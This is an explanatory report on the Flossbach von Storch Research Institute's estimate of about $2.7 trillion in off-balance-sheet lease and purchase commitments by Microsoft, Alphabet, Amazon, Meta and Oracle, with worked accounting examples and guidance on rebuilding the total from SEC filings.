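# The Flossbach von Storch estimate of $2.7 trillion in off-balance-sheet AI commitments

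## What the estimate says and the accounting needed to follow it

In October 2026 the Flossbach von Storch Research Institute, the research arm of a German asset manager, estimated the future AI commitments of five American technology companies at $2.7 trillion. The five are Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Meta (Facebook's parent) and Oracle. Analysts call them hyperscalers because they run data centers on the largest scale. They have signed contracts to pay this money over the coming years, but almost none of it appears yet among the debts on their balance sheets. The commitments are mainly leases on data centers that landlords have not yet handed over, and long-term contracts to buy chips, memory, energy, software licences and the like.

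The work behind the estimate dates from August, when the total was slightly lower. In *Hyperscalers*, Christof Schürmann (2026) compared the five companies' latest accounts with those from five years earlier and calculated a total of just over $2.6 trillion. Leases not yet commenced accounted for just under $1.1 trillion, and other commitments accounted for $1.55 trillion. In 2021 these two items were $68 billion and $129 billion, so the total grew more than thirteenfold in five years.

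The $2.7 trillion covers more than AI, because Schürmann counted the whole amount that each company disclosed and did not try to separate AI from other business. The study says only that the leases may, for example, involve data centers, and the other commitments include software licences and energy, some of which a company would need even without AI. Most of the increase is probably due to the AI boom, since the commitments were so small before it, but that is an inference from the timing.

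### The institute, its owner and the author

The institute publishes papers on the economy and financial markets. Its director is the economist Gunther Schnabl, who spoke in that role at a Deloitte conference in Frankfurt in February (Schnabl 2026, *The Global Macroeconomic Outlook in the Age of Trump*). AI spending is a recurring subject in the institute's papers. In another paper from August, the Flossbach von Storch Research Institute (2026) calculated that hardware and software investment together had reached 4.8 percent of US economic output. Schürmann has written about balance sheets for the institute before, including in a 2022 paper on companies with few tangible assets in their accounts.

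The owner, Flossbach von Storch SE, invests other people's money, much of it in shares, and some of those shares are in the companies under study. HedgeTrace's *FLOSSBACH VON STORCH SE*, a listing of the firm's holdings for the last quarter of 2025, has Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon as the three largest positions. They made up about 19 percent of a $25.2 billion portfolio. A later snapshot, VCP Scanner's *FLOSSBACH VON STORCH AG 13F Portfolio*, has a smaller total of $21.4 billion, with Alphabet and Microsoft still in front and Amazon fourth. (A 13F is a quarterly report in which large investors list their American shares, so the firm's other assets are missing from it.)

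A firm with that portfolio has no obvious reason to make three of its biggest holdings look weaker than they are, but it does have a view of the market. Its founder, Bert Flossbach, wrote in October that the exceptional cycle of AI investment would inevitably stop or shrink, in a column titled *Flossbach von Storch* for the Italian news agency Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor. A week later, in a second column for the agency under the same title, he called the spending a bet on the future but said that companies such as Alphabet and Meta did not risk collapse, because their core business brings in so much cash. The firm's view matters more for the estimate's wording than for its arithmetic, which anyone can check because the inputs are public.

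### Balance sheets, liabilities and commitments

A balance sheet lists what a company owns and what it owes on a single day. One side lists its assets, such as cash, buildings, servers and money that customers have yet to pay. The other side lists its liabilities, which are the amounts owed that accounting rules require it to record, and its equity, which is what remains for the shareholders. Equity equals assets minus liabilities, so the two sides always match.

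In Schürmann's table, the five companies have assets of just under $3.5 trillion and equity of about $1.9 trillion. That leaves roughly $1.55 trillion of recorded liabilities, including bonds, unpaid bills and leases already running. The commitments outside the balance sheet are therefore about 1.7 times as large as all the liabilities on it.

Such a large sum can be missing from balance sheets because commitments to buy goods generally don't yet count as liabilities. The Financial Accounting Standards Board, which writes the American rules, defines a liability as a present obligation to transfer an economic benefit. A company has a present obligation once it has received goods it hasn't paid for. If it has only ordered them, it must pay only if the supplier delivers. Accountants call a contract that neither side has performed "executory" and normally leave it off the balance sheet. The company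 still discloses its promise to pay as a commitment in the notes to the accounts.

A hypothetical firm has $30 million in cash and a $10 million bank loan, so its equity is $20 million. It orders a $10 million machine for delivery next year and will pay a month after it arrives. Leaving aside the firm's other business, its accounts change as follows (in millions of dollars).

| Stage | Cash | Machine | Total assets | Liabilities | Equity | Commitment in the notes |
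|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the order | 30 | 0 | 30 | 10 | 20 | 0 |
| After signing | 30 | 0 | 30 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| After delivery | 30 | 10 | 40 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| After payment | 20 | 10 | 30 | 10 | 20 | 0 |

Signing the contract does not change the balance sheet. When the supplier delivers the machine, it has met its obligation, so the firm records a $10 million asset and a $10 million liability for the unpaid bill. The commitment then no longer appears in the notes. Paying the bill removes the liability and reduces cash by the same amount. The cost reduces profits only afterwards, through depreciation of $2 million a year if the machine lasts five years.

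If the firm instead recorded the order on the day of signing, it would have to enter both the $10 million bill and its claim to a machine worth $10 million. Equity would stay at $20 million, but the share of assets it finances would drop from 67 to 50 percent, although no machine or money had changed hands. The balance sheet would grow with every order and shrink with every cancellation. Leaving such contracts out avoids these swings, but the firm may be unable to get out of the order, and a bank considering a second loan would want to know about it. As a compromise, firms disclose such contracts in the notes.

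A firm sometimes has to make an entry before delivery. If it pays a $2 million deposit at signing, it immediately records the deposit as an advance to the supplier, and its remaining commitment is $8 million. Under American rules, a firm must also record a loss when inventory it has a binding order to buy is now worth less than the agreed price. A retailer that has to pay $10 million for stock now worth $7 million must record the $3 million loss without waiting for delivery.

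A data center lease starts out much like the order for the machine. The tenant has signed, but the landlord has not yet made the building available, so neither side has performed. Fortune (2026), summarizing a report by the credit rating agency Moody's, likewise explained that leases that have not begun are off the balance sheet, and that the companies will record them as the leases begin and the landlords meet their obligations.

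Companies account for energy and services contracts differently. A company that agrees to buy $10 million of electricity over five years never shows a $10 million liability. It records each month's power as an expense when it uses it, and owes that month's bill for a few weeks before paying. The notes to its financial statements disclose the remaining commitment, which shrinks as the company uses the power.

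In *Hyperscalers*, an interview publicising the study on the institute's web page, Schürmann said that the commitments show how much the companies' balance sheets will grow "at the very least". The example of the machine does not support that. Total assets rose to $40 million on delivery and went back to $30 million on payment, because the firm had swapped cash for a machine. They would have stayed higher only if the firm had borrowed the money or earned it in the meantime. Buying the electricity produces no lasting growth at all. The $2.7 trillion thus measures payments to come. How much of it enlarges the balance sheets depends on what the companies buy and how they fund it.

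### Where companies disclose their commitments

Companies with shares on American exchanges file a 10-K with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, after each fiscal year and a 10-Q after each of the first three quarters. Both reports contain a balance sheet, followed by notes that explain the figures and add what they leave out. Companies usually disclose leases that have not yet commenced in a sentence or two of the note on leases. Purchase commitments appear in their own note or in one that also covers lawsuits and other contingencies, and some companies put them in the section where management discusses future cash needs.

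Neither amount has a line on the balance sheet, so a reader who downloads only the standard items from a data service can easily miss both. Schürmann therefore read the reports themselves and checked many of the figures against Bloomberg's data.

The five companies' fiscal years end on different dates, so the August study relied on different types of filings. It could use a full 10-K for Microsoft, whose fiscal year ends on June 30, and Oracle, whose year ends on May 31. For Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, it used the 10-Q for the quarter to June 30, which is less detailed. Alphabet did not update its purchase commitments in its mid-2021 10-Q, so Schürmann's starting figure for that company dates from the end of 2020. Alphabet expressly includes content licences, energy contracts and open purchase orders in these commitments, but Schürmann warned that the exact composition may vary from company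 to company.

The amounts in these disclosures are usually undiscounted, meaning they are the plain sum of the future payments, with no reduction for those due later. The alternative is present value, which is what the payments are worth today at a given interest rate. For example, a single payment of $10 million due in a year and ten yearly payments of $1 million starting in a year both have an undiscounted total of $10 million. At 5 percent, the first has a present value of $9.5 million and the second $7.7 million.

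The difference is large for long contracts, and it weakens the comparison with recorded liabilities above. Companies record a lease that has started at present value, but disclose a future lease as the undiscounted sum of its payments. The ratio of 1.7 therefore compares undiscounted commitments with liabilities that are partly discounted. It would be lower if both were measured the same way, but calculating how much lower would require the payment dates of thousands of contracts, most of which the companies do not publish.

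### "Verpflichtungen", "liabilities" and "promised to invest"

The institute published the August study in German and English, and the two versions describe the companies' commitments differently. In the German text, *Hyperscaler*, Schürmann (2026) used the word "Verpflichtungen", which can mean obligations in a broad sense, including any promise in a contract, but can also be translated as "liabilities". In the abstract of the English version, the companies are "accumulating liabilities" of more than $2.6 trillion. But in the English abstract printed in the German version, and on the web page, they "have promised to invest" that sum.

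The accounting and the German vocabulary both support the broad reading. A liability is by definition something that a company records, and on the same pages Schürmann described the $2.6 trillion as obligations that the balance sheets do not yet reflect. Schürmann used "Schulden" (debts) or "Verbindlichkeiten" (the usual heading for liabilities on a German balance sheet) for amounts that the companies do record, and a chart in the study separates "Leasingverbindlichkeiten" (leases already recorded) from lease contracts that have not begun. German commercial law makes a similar distinction by requiring companies to state in their notes the total of their "sonstige finanzielle Verpflichtungen" (other financial obligations) that the balance sheet does not contain.

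The bill for each of these "liabilities" arrives with the thing bought or, for electricity, month by month as the company uses the power. A reader who took the word literally might add $2.6 trillion to the five companies' recorded liabilities and nothing to their assets. That would turn their equity of $1.9 trillion into a deficit of about $0.7 trillion and wrongly make them look insolvent.

"Promised to invest" is closer but too narrow, so "commitments" is the better word. It also covers electricity and content licences, which are running costs, and leases, where the landlord pays for the building and the tenant promises rent.

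Two smaller slips in the English version can also mislead. It translates Schürmann's "derzeit eingegangene Verpflichtungen" (obligations the companies have entered into so far) as "current obligations". In accounting English, a current obligation falls due within a year, but the study counts both short-term and long-term agreements. The English version also translates "gut 2,6 Billionen" (slightly more than 2.6 trillion) as "well over $2.6 trillion". The company figures in Schürmann's appendix add up to $2.646 trillion, so the German wording is accurate.

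## How to rebuild the total from company filings

The August total of $2.646 trillion is the sum of ten numbers, two from each of five companies' reports to the SEC. These reports are free to read on EDGAR, the regulator's online database. To repeat the calculation, a reader needs the 2026 10-Ks of Oracle and Microsoft and the mid-2026 10-Qs of the other three companies.

### Finding and adding the ten numbers

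Leases are the easier item to find. American accounting rules require a tenant to disclose leases that have not yet commenced if they create significant rights and obligations. Companies tend to use the rule's wording, so searching a filing for "not yet commenced" usually finds the right sentence. Some companies report separate amounts for operating leases and finance leases, the two classes under American rules, and the reader has to add them.

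Companies have no standard phrase for purchase commitments, but useful search terms are "purchase commitments", "purchase obligations", "contractual commitments" and "non-cancelable". Some companies also print a table of all their future payments, which can include loans and leases that are already on the balance sheet. Only the rows for purchases and similar contracts belong in the off-balance-sheet total. The units also need checking, because tables in these filings are mostly in millions of dollars, while the sentences around them often use billions.

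Schürmann called the purchase commitments and similar contracts "other obligations". These are the amounts in the study's appendix, in billions of dollars, with the totals added:

| Company | Reporting date | Leases not yet commenced | Other obligations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | June 30, 2026 | 91 | 811 | 902 |
| Amazon | June 30, 2026 | 137 | 148 | 285 |
| Meta | June 30, 2026 | 279 | 349 | 628 |
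| Microsoft | June 30, 2026 | 329 | 229 | 558 |
| Oracle | May 31, 2026 | 260 | 13 | 273 |
| All five | | 1,096 | 1,550 | 2,646 |

Alphabet accounts for about a third of the total, almost entirely because of its purchase contracts. These make up 31 percent of the total, so an error in the $811 billion figure, or a change in what Alphabet includes in it, would affect the result more than one anywhere else in the table. By contrast, 95 percent of Oracle's commitments are leases. The ranking of the companies therefore depends heavily on what one counts. Alphabet has the largest total but the smallest amount of future leases, so a ranking by data center leases alone would put Microsoft first and Alphabet last.

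The ten amounts are rounded to whole billions, so each may be off by up to half a billion dollars. The exact total could therefore be anywhere between $2,641 billion and $2,651 billion, though it is very unlikely to be near either end.

Adding up the five companies' commitments can also double-count some of them when one company buys from another. Suppose one rents computing power from another, which leases a data center to provide it. The total can then include both the first company's contract and the second company's lease, although only the rent on the lease goes outside the group. Schürmann did not describe any deduction for such contracts, so the group as a whole may pay outsiders less than the total.

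### Checking the result

Schürmann checked figures against Bloomberg's data and in some cases used Bloomberg's standardized numbers directly. The study does not mark which ones, so a reader who finds a different amount in a filing can't immediately tell whether the cause is a mistake, an adjustment or Bloomberg's classification. The adjustments Schürmann explained in detail concern cash and debt, such as deducting $94 billion of SpaceX shares from Alphabet's liquid funds because Alphabet cannot yet freely sell them. The study describes no comparable adjustment to the two commitment items. If one of those does not match the filing, the first thing to check is which contracts the company's figure covers.

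A news article provides a partial outside check. *Pariu de 1.160 de miliarde de dolari pe inteligența artificială* (2026), published by the Romanian business site money.ro five days before the study, put five Big Tech companies' data center contracts at $1.16 trillion and their recorded lease liabilities at about $285 billion. Schürmann's figures for recorded leases add up to $287 billion, close enough that both counts probably cover the same five companies.

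The two counts differ more on future leases, where the $1.16 trillion exceeds Schürmann's $1.096 trillion by $64 billion, or 6 percent. This is possibly because companies sometimes sign large leases after the quarter ends and disclose them separately in the same filing. Including these leases gives a higher total than stopping at the balance sheet date. Either method is defensible if it is applied to all five companies.

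### The comparison with 2021

For the starting point, Schürmann took the same two items from the reports of five years earlier. Again in billions of dollars:

| Company | Leases not yet commenced, 2021 | Other obligations, 2021 | Total, 2021 | Total, 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 7 | 11 | 18 | 902 | 50-fold |
| Amazon | 40 | 54 | 94 | 285 | 3-fold |
| Meta | 7 | 21 | 28 | 628 | 22-fold |
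| Microsoft | 13 | 41 | 54 | 558 | 10-fold |
| Oracle | 1 | 2 | 3 | 273 | 91-fold |
| All five | 68 | 129 | 197 | 2,646 | 13-fold |

The total grew thirteenfold, but growth varied widely between companies. Amazon already had large commitments in 2021, when it accounted for almost half of the group's total, and has since only tripled them. The other four companies' commitments grew from $103 billion to $2,361 billion, or about 23-fold. In dollars, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft together account for more than four-fifths of the increase.

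Oracle's multiple appears to be the largest, but it is the least reliable. Its 2021 total is the sum of two very small rounded numbers, so the exact amount could be anywhere from $2 billion to $4 billion, which puts the growth between about 70-fold and 140-fold. It is better to describe the total as rising from almost nothing to $273 billion.

Alphabet's $11 billion of other obligations is the least reliable figure in its row because it is six months older than the other 2021 figures. This hardly affects the result for the group. Even if these commitments had doubled to $22 billion by June 2021, the group's total would have been $208 billion and its growth still almost thirteenfold. Alphabet's own growth multiple would change much more, falling from 50 to 31.

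The companies' growth explains only a small part of the increase. Over these five years, the five companies' total assets rose from $1,331 billion to $3,488 billion. If their commitments had grown at the same rate, they would now be about $516 billion, less than a fifth of the actual total. Instead, commitments rose from 15 percent of total assets to 76 percent.

The comparison uses only a start and an end date, so it doesn't show when the commitments grew. Growth averaged 68 percent a year, but it may well have been slow at first and very fast in the last year or two. Dating the increase requires collecting the same two items from the reports in between.

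### Errors to avoid

The easiest mistake is to use each company's latest annual report, which mixes figures from different dates. Alphabet, Amazon and Meta end their fiscal years in December, so in August 2026 their latest 10-Ks gave figures for December 2025, five or six months older than Oracle's and Microsoft's. Together, these three companies have added an average of roughly $170 billion of commitments every six months since 2021, and their recent pace has probably been faster. The study's dates differ by only one month, for Oracle, which is the smallest gap the companies' fiscal calendars allow.

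In a quarterly report (10-Q), the SEC allows companies to leave out notes that would largely repeat the last annual report, as long as nothing material has changed. If a 10-Q has no figure for purchase commitments, the commitments still exist. The reader should use the amount from the last filing that gives one and write its date next to it, as Schürmann did for Alphabet's 2021 figure. Entering zero would understate the total, and entering the old amount without a date would make it look as if the company had signed nothing new.

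Comparisons between companies are risky because each decides, within the rules, which contracts to put under which heading. Alphabet's other obligations are 62 times as large as Oracle's, while its balance sheet is only three and a half times as large. Part of that gap reflects how much each company buys, but part may be due to what each counts, since Alphabet includes open purchase orders and another company may disclose only contracts it cannot cancel. The figures are safer for following one company over time, though it helps to compare the wording of the note in both years, because adding a type of contract to the definition raises the amount even if the company has made no new commitments.

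The largest error, a factor of a thousand, comes from mistranslation. A German "Billion" is an English trillion, and an English billion is a German "Milliarde". In the German version of the study, the Flossbach von Storch Research Institute (2026) gives the five companies' total assets as "knapp 3,5 Billionen Dollar", or just under $3.5 trillion. The same paragraph gives the oil company ExxonMobil's total assets as "464 Milliarden Dollar", or $464 billion. Translating the first amount as $3.5 billion would put the combined assets of five of the world's largest companies at less than a hundredth of ExxonMobil's.

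Punctuation can also mislead. German uses a comma for decimals and a point to separate thousands, and some of these points remain in the English version. Its table gives Amazon's total assets as "1.096" billion dollars, which means $1,096 billion. The five companies' leases not yet commenced happen to total the same amount, so a reader who searches the table for that figure to confirm the lease total will find Amazon's assets instead. The Romanian headline uses the same convention, so its "1.160 de miliarde" means $1,160 billion.

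### Where the $2.7 trillion comes from

The $2.7 trillion total does not appear in the August study, the interview with Schürmann or Bert Flossbach's October columns, which discuss AI spending at length. In one column, for Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor, Flossbach cited spending forecasts of about $750 billion for 2026, more than $900 billion for 2027 and $1 trillion a year from 2028. The forecasts for 2026 to 2028 coincidentally add up to a similar figure, at least $2.65 trillion, but they include spending that is not yet under contract and some items outside Schürmann's total.

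It is unclear how the institute got from the August total to the October figure, but the change may have been small. Any total from $2,650 billion up to $2,750 billion rounds to $2.7 trillion, and the August total is only $4 billion below that range.

Rounding twice could explain the $2.7 trillion figure. The published total of $2,646 billion rounds to $2.6 trillion. The exact total would have to reach $2,650 billion to round to $2.7 trillion, and that would require nearly all ten company figures to be at the extreme end of their rounding errors. If those errors are random, the chance of that is about one in 3.6 million. Someone summarizing the study could much more easily have reached $2.7 trillion by rounding the two parts before adding them. The leases round to $1.1 trillion, and the other obligations round from $1.55 trillion to $1.6 trillion.

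A newer report from Oracle is another possible explanation. Oracle's first fiscal quarter ended on August 31, and it normally reports in September. The other four companies don't publish their figures for the third calendar quarter until late October, so for most of that month a researcher could have updated only Oracle's row. An increase of $4 billion in Oracle's commitments would have been enough, and they had grown by an average of $13.5 billion a quarter since 2021. They could also have fallen, because a lease is no longer counted once it begins.

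Replacing Oracle's $260 billion and $13 billion with the amounts in its 10-Q for August 31 would test this explanation. The other four companies contribute $2,373 billion, so Oracle's new total would have to be at least $277 billion and less than $377 billion for the sum to round to $2.7 trillion. A total in that range would show only that the explanation is possible, but any other total would rule it out unless other rows changed too.

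The investment bank Morgan Stanley published its own estimate on August 25. According to a Chinese summary, 金融界's *大摩：AI相关表外承诺规模突破3万亿美元* (2026), the bank put the undiscounted commitments of the same five companies at more than $2.7 trillion, including $890 billion for Alphabet. Someone could have confused the two estimates, or the Flossbach von Storch institute could have adopted the bank's total.

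The bank and Schürmann must have counted some contracts differently. The bank's figure for Alphabet is $12 billion lower than Schürmann's, but its total is at least $54 billion higher, so it must have counted at least $66 billion more for the other four companies. Neither rounding nor new filings can explain that difference, because the bank also worked from the latest SEC filings and Oracle's August quarter had not yet ended.

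A higher lease figure would have the same effect. Replacing Schürmann's $1,096 billion of future leases with the $1,160 billion reported by money.ro raises the total to $2,710 billion. The institute could have reached $2.7 trillion without any new quarterly report, for instance by later adding leases signed after the balance sheet date, but there is no evidence that it did so.

All of these explanations fit the number, but none has direct support. The choice between them matters little for most purposes, because even the highest total that rounds to $2.7 trillion is only 4 percent above the August total. It does matter for measuring growth, because the apparent increase of $54 billion in two months, from $2,646 billion to $2,700 billion, may be entirely due to rounding. The August figure is the better starting point for calculations because it has a date and a row for each company.

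### Bringing the sum up to September 2026

The next reports are 10-Qs, covering the quarter to September 30 for Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, and the quarter to August 31 for Oracle. To update the total, the reader replaces each of the ten amounts and records its filing date. Microsoft and Oracle need the most care, because their August figures came from annual reports and their next filings are less detailed. If neither company gives a new amount for purchase commitments, the reader has to carry over $242 billion from the August total. That is only 9 percent of it, so the update would still be worth doing.

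A change in a company's lease figure is a net change, so it can be much smaller than the value of the new leases the company signed. Suppose a company has $100 billion of future leases at the end of June. By the end of September it has signed new ones worth $30 billion, and landlords have handed over buildings whose leases accounted for $20 billion of the original amount. Those leases move to the balance sheet at their present value, which is less than $20 billion. The figure for future leases is now $110 billion, only $10 billion higher than in June.

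The figure may therefore fall because a company received many buildings in one quarter, not because it is cutting back. To check, the reader can look at how much recorded lease liabilities rose and at the assets obtained in exchange for new lease liabilities, which companies usually report in the lease note or with the cash flow statement. Purchase commitments can also fall without a cutback.

The September total is probably higher than $2.7 trillion. If the five companies added about $122 billion, their quarterly average since 2021, their commitments would have reached $2.77 trillion. If the commitments instead grew by almost 14 percent, the average quarterly rate over the same period, the total would be $3.01 trillion. Both figures are projected from two data points five years apart, and one very large contract, or a batch of leases starting at once, could put the actual total outside that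 range.

The German article *3,2 Billionen Dollar* (2026), published on the financial news site finanznachrichten.de in early November, put the "hidden AI debts" of the large tech companies at $3.2 trillion and reported that they had almost doubled in six months. If this count covers the same five companies and the same two items, the October figure was half a trillion dollars too low within weeks. The total would also have been only a little above $1.6 trillion in the spring, and most of the increase would have come before the August study.

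The November figure of $3.2 trillion is for "large tech companies", a loose description that may cover more than the five hyperscalers. A wider group would produce a higher total without any growth. Morgan Stanley's August count came to more than $3.1 trillion once it included the chip companies Nvidia and Broadcom, as 金融界 reported, so $3.2 trillion would be an increase of at most $0.1 trillion, or about 3 percent. The November figure is a reason to expect a higher September total for the five hyperscalers, but the size of the increase has to come from comparing the ten lines in the new filings with the same ten lines from the summer.

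## How to read the data center leases that have not begun

Leases that have not begun make up just under $1.1 trillion of the August total. Most should eventually reach the five companies' balance sheets, but at lower amounts than those in the notes, because companies discount the rent when a lease begins. The rules are in ASC 842, the American accounting standard for leases, which most listed companies adopted in 2019. Before then, tenants could keep many long leases off the balance sheet for the whole term. Now they must add any lease longer than a year to the balance sheet when it begins.

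### From signing to the yearly expense

When a tenant signs a contract, it first decides whether the contract is a lease. A lease gives the tenant control of a specific asset for a period, such as a particular building or a hall inside it. A contract for computing power from whichever servers the supplier chooses is usually a service contract, so its cost belongs with the purchase commitments. If the contract is a lease, the tenant discloses it in the notes. As with the order for the machine, the tenant records only money it has already spent, such as rent paid in advance.

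The liability arises at commencement, the day the landlord makes the building available, even if the tenant has not yet paid rent or switched on a server. If the tenant needs six months to install its equipment and the landlord charges no rent for that time, the lease still commences at the start of the six months.

The tenant then records a lease liability, which is the present value of the rent it still has to pay. It discounts the rent at the interest rate built into the lease or, if it can't work that out, at the rate it would pay on a secured loan of similar length. It also records a right-of-use asset, which is its right to use the building until the lease ends. The asset starts at the same amount as the liability, apart from adjustments for items such as prepaid rent, so recording the lease does not change the tenant's equity.

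The yearly expense depends on the type of lease. A finance lease gives the tenant most of the building's value, for example by covering most of its remaining life. The tenant writes off the asset in equal yearly amounts and adds interest on the liability, so the expense is highest in the first year. Any other lease is an operating lease, and its expense is normally the same every year. The tenant calculates the first-day liability the same way for both types.

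A lease signed in 2026 for a building due in 2028 therefore appears only in the notes for about two years. But a tenant that controls the building during construction, for instance because it can take over the half-finished structure at any time, has to record the building as its own asset during that period.

### A 15-year lease in numbers

Suppose a tenant signs a 15-year lease in 2026 at a rent of $1 billion a year. The landlord hands over the data center on June 30, 2028, and the rent is due at the end of each lease year, starting on June 30, 2029. Until the handover, the tenant discloses in its notes that it has signed a 15-year lease that will commence in 2028, with future payments of $15 billion.

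At 5 percent, the first payment is worth $0.95 billion on the day of the handover and the last is worth $0.48 billion. The present value of all 15, in billions of dollars, is:

(1 − 1.05⁻¹⁵) / 0.05 = 10.38

The accounts then develop as follows (in billions of dollars):

| Date | Not yet commenced, in the notes | Lease liability | Right-of-use asset |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | 15.0 | 0 | 0 |
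| December 31, 2027 | 15.0 | 0 | 0 |
| June 30, 2028, at handover | 0 | 10.4 | 10.4 |
| June 30, 2029, after the first rent | 0 | 9.9 | 9.9 (operating) or 9.7 (finance) |

In the first year, interest adds $0.52 billion to the liability and the rent payments reduce it by $1 billion. If this is an operating lease, the expense is $1 billion every year. If it is a finance lease, the expense is $1.21 billion in the first year ($0.69 billion of amortization on the asset and $0.52 billion of interest) and falls to $0.74 billion in the last. The total expense over the term is $15 billion in both cases.

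The $4.6 billion difference between the note and the first-day liability is interest. The tenant still has to pay it, but records it year by year. Microsoft (2026) published the same calculation in its latest annual report for finance leases that had already begun. It owed $89.7 billion in future payments, subtracted $23.1 billion of interest and recorded a liability of $66.6 billion. The average discount rate was 4.5 percent and the average remaining term was 13 years.

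Readers can roughly estimate the liability Oracle will record when its future leases begin, because those leases are all of similar length. Oracle (2026) reported in its notes $260 billion of leases that had not begun, with terms of 15 to 19 years, and an average discount rate of 5.7 percent on its existing leases. At that rate, with equal rents paid at the end of each year, the liabilities would total about $172 billion if every lease ran for 15 years and $156 billion if every lease ran for 19, or 66 and 60 percent of the reported amount. The share would be lower if rents rose over time, as they do in many property leases.

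Dividing $260 billion by the same lease terms gives a yearly rent of roughly $14 billion to $17 billion once all these leases have begun. Oracle's total lease expense in the year to May 2026 was $3.4 billion.

### Renewal options

The tenant in the example could instead sign for five years, with two options to renew, each for another five years at the same rent. Under ASC 842, a renewal period counts only if the tenant is "reasonably certain" to use the option. The standard gives no percentage, but Moody's treats this as a probability of more than 70 percent, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Moody’s flags $662 billion risk at the heart of the data center*. The tenant has to judge whether it has strong economic reasons to stay, such as a rent well below the market or costly alterations it would lose by moving.

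If the tenant isn't reasonably certain to renew, the same building produces much smaller figures (in billions of dollars):

| | 15-year lease | Five-year lease with two renewal options |
|---|---|---|
| In the notes before commencement | 15.0 | 5.0 |
| Lease liability on the first day | 10.4 | 4.3 |
| Rent if the tenant stays 15 years | 15.0 | 15.0 |

The disclosed amount falls by two-thirds and the first-day liability by 58 percent, although the building and the yearly rent are the same. If the tenant renews for five years at a time, and decides only shortly before each term ends, its liability for this building never gets much above $4.3 billion. The smaller figures are correct because the tenant can leave after five years, but the notes don't show what the building will cost over its useful life.

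The first term is even shorter for Hyperion, a data center under construction in Louisiana that belongs to a joint venture in which Meta has a minority stake. *Data Centers*, a lecture by the Columbia Business School professor Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), describes Meta's contract as five consecutive four-year leases from 2029 to 2049. Four years is about as long as a generation of computing equipment lasts, so Meta can reconsider how much space it needs each time it replaces its servers. According to Van Nieuwerburgh, Meta counts only the first four years because the renewals are less than 70 percent likely.

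Lichtenberg reported a first commitment of about $12.3 billion for Meta data center leases that begin in 2029, presumably the Hyperion leases. If so, and if the rent stayed the same, all five terms would cost about $61 billion. Meta has since agreed to a similar lease for a campus in El Paso, Texas. According to Arkolith's *Meta's $279B AI Leases Test the Balance Sheet* (2026), that lease has a first term of four years and four options to extend, for up to 20 years in all.

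Short leases with many renewals are important for certain large projects, but the filings do not support treating them as the new norm or assuming that they make up most of the $1.1 trillion. Van Nieuwerburgh contrasted traditional data center leases of 10 to 15 years with AI-era leases of four to six. However, Oracle's future leases all run for at least 15 years, and Meta signed about $68 billion of conventional leases in July with terms of 18 to 20 years (BTW Media, 2026).

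Options can also make the disclosed figure larger. In the third quarter of 2025, Alphabet's $42.6 billion of future lease payments included the price of a purchase option that it was reasonably certain to use, so part of that sum was the cost of buying an asset at the end of a lease, not rent. As with renewals, the years after a tenant could end a lease early count only if the tenant is reasonably certain to stay.

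### What Microsoft, Meta and Oracle have leased

Microsoft, Meta and Oracle have the largest amounts of future leases and describe them as follows. The Microsoft and Meta entries are as of June 30, 2026, and the Oracle entry is as of May 31.

| Company | Expected start | Length | Assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | July 2026 to June 2033 | 1 to 20 years | Mainly data centers |
| Meta | 2026 to 2036 | Over 1 year to 30 years | Data centers, colocation space, some network infrastructure |
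| Oracle | June 2026 to May 2029 | 15 to 19 years | Almost entirely data centers |

Colocation space is room for a company's own servers in a data center that someone else runs. The ranges for Microsoft and Meta are so wide that you can learn little from them about the typical lease. A single one-year lease for a few million dollars could set Microsoft's lower limit. Neither company publishes an average length for its future leases, so applying the Oracle calculation above to them would be guesswork.

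Oracle, Microsoft and Meta do not give separate amounts for computing equipment. Oracle's leases are very probably for buildings with their power and cooling, because AI hardware lasts only four to six years and it would not make sense to rent it for 15. Microsoft's and Meta's figures could more plausibly include equipment. Microsoft says that it leases "certain equipment" in general, though not specifically under the leases that have not begun. Meta's *Commitments and Contingencies* (2026), a note to its March accounts, includes "certain network infrastructure" in the leases that had not commenced. Two Chinese news reports on Meta's latest quarterly filing, 界面新闻's *AI支出计划引发担忧，Meta信用风险指标升至新高* (2026) and 金融界's *Meta未来支出承诺增至约8250亿美元，大部分用于人工智能算力及基础设施* (2026), also mention leases on energy infrastructure.

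A company that rents only the building must still pay for the equipment, which makes up most of the cost of a data center. Van Nieuwerburgh put the cost of a 200-megawatt data center for AI training at $8.2 billion, of which the building accounts for $2.2 billion and additional power infrastructure for $0.4 billion. The remaining $5.6 billion is for servers, networking and storage. The tenant may already have ordered some of this equipment, which would then be included in the purchase commitments, but it has probably not ordered all the chips for a building that opens in 2030.

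Meta's July leases may also explain why the Romanian count of future leases is higher than Schürmann's. Adding their $68 billion to Schürmann's figure gives $1.164 trillion, almost exactly the Romanian number, and brings total commitments to $2.714 trillion. The match could be a coincidence, but it makes leases signed after the balance sheet date the best explanation for the Romanian figure and a plausible one for the institute's $2.7 trillion.

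BTW Media warned against adding the July leases to Meta's June total of $279 billion, because other leases might have begun or changed in the meantime. By the end of September, the total was $355.7 billion, according to 金融界. The July leases account for $68 billion of the $77 billion increase, since none of them was due to begin before 2027. Other changes, including new leases and leases that began, added a net total of about $9 billion.

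### Why the class of lease affects capital expenditure

Whether a lease is classed as a finance lease or an operating lease does not affect the total of leases not yet commenced, but it matters when comparing what happens after they begin. Finance leases make up about 75 percent of the lease liabilities Microsoft already records, while operating leases make up about 80 percent of Oracle's. Microsoft counts new finance leases in its reported capital expenditure, but not operating leases.

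Schürmann noted that Microsoft recently raised the expected life of its data centers and office buildings from 15 years to 25. Under ASC 842, a company can treat a lease as a finance lease if it covers at least 75 percent of the asset's remaining life. A 15-year lease on a new building used to cover 100 percent of the building's expected life and now covers 60 percent, so it becomes an operating lease unless it meets one of the standard's other tests.

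For this reason, Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, expects more of the company's future data center leases to be operating leases. According to CFO Dive (2026), the accounting change lowered Microsoft's expected capital expenditure for 2026 from $190 billion to about $175 billion, while its underlying plans stayed largely the same. The change doesn't reduce the rent in any contract or alter the $329 billion total for future leases. A reader who looked only at capital expenditure could mistake the change for a spending cut of about $15 billion.

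### What can keep a signed lease from commencing

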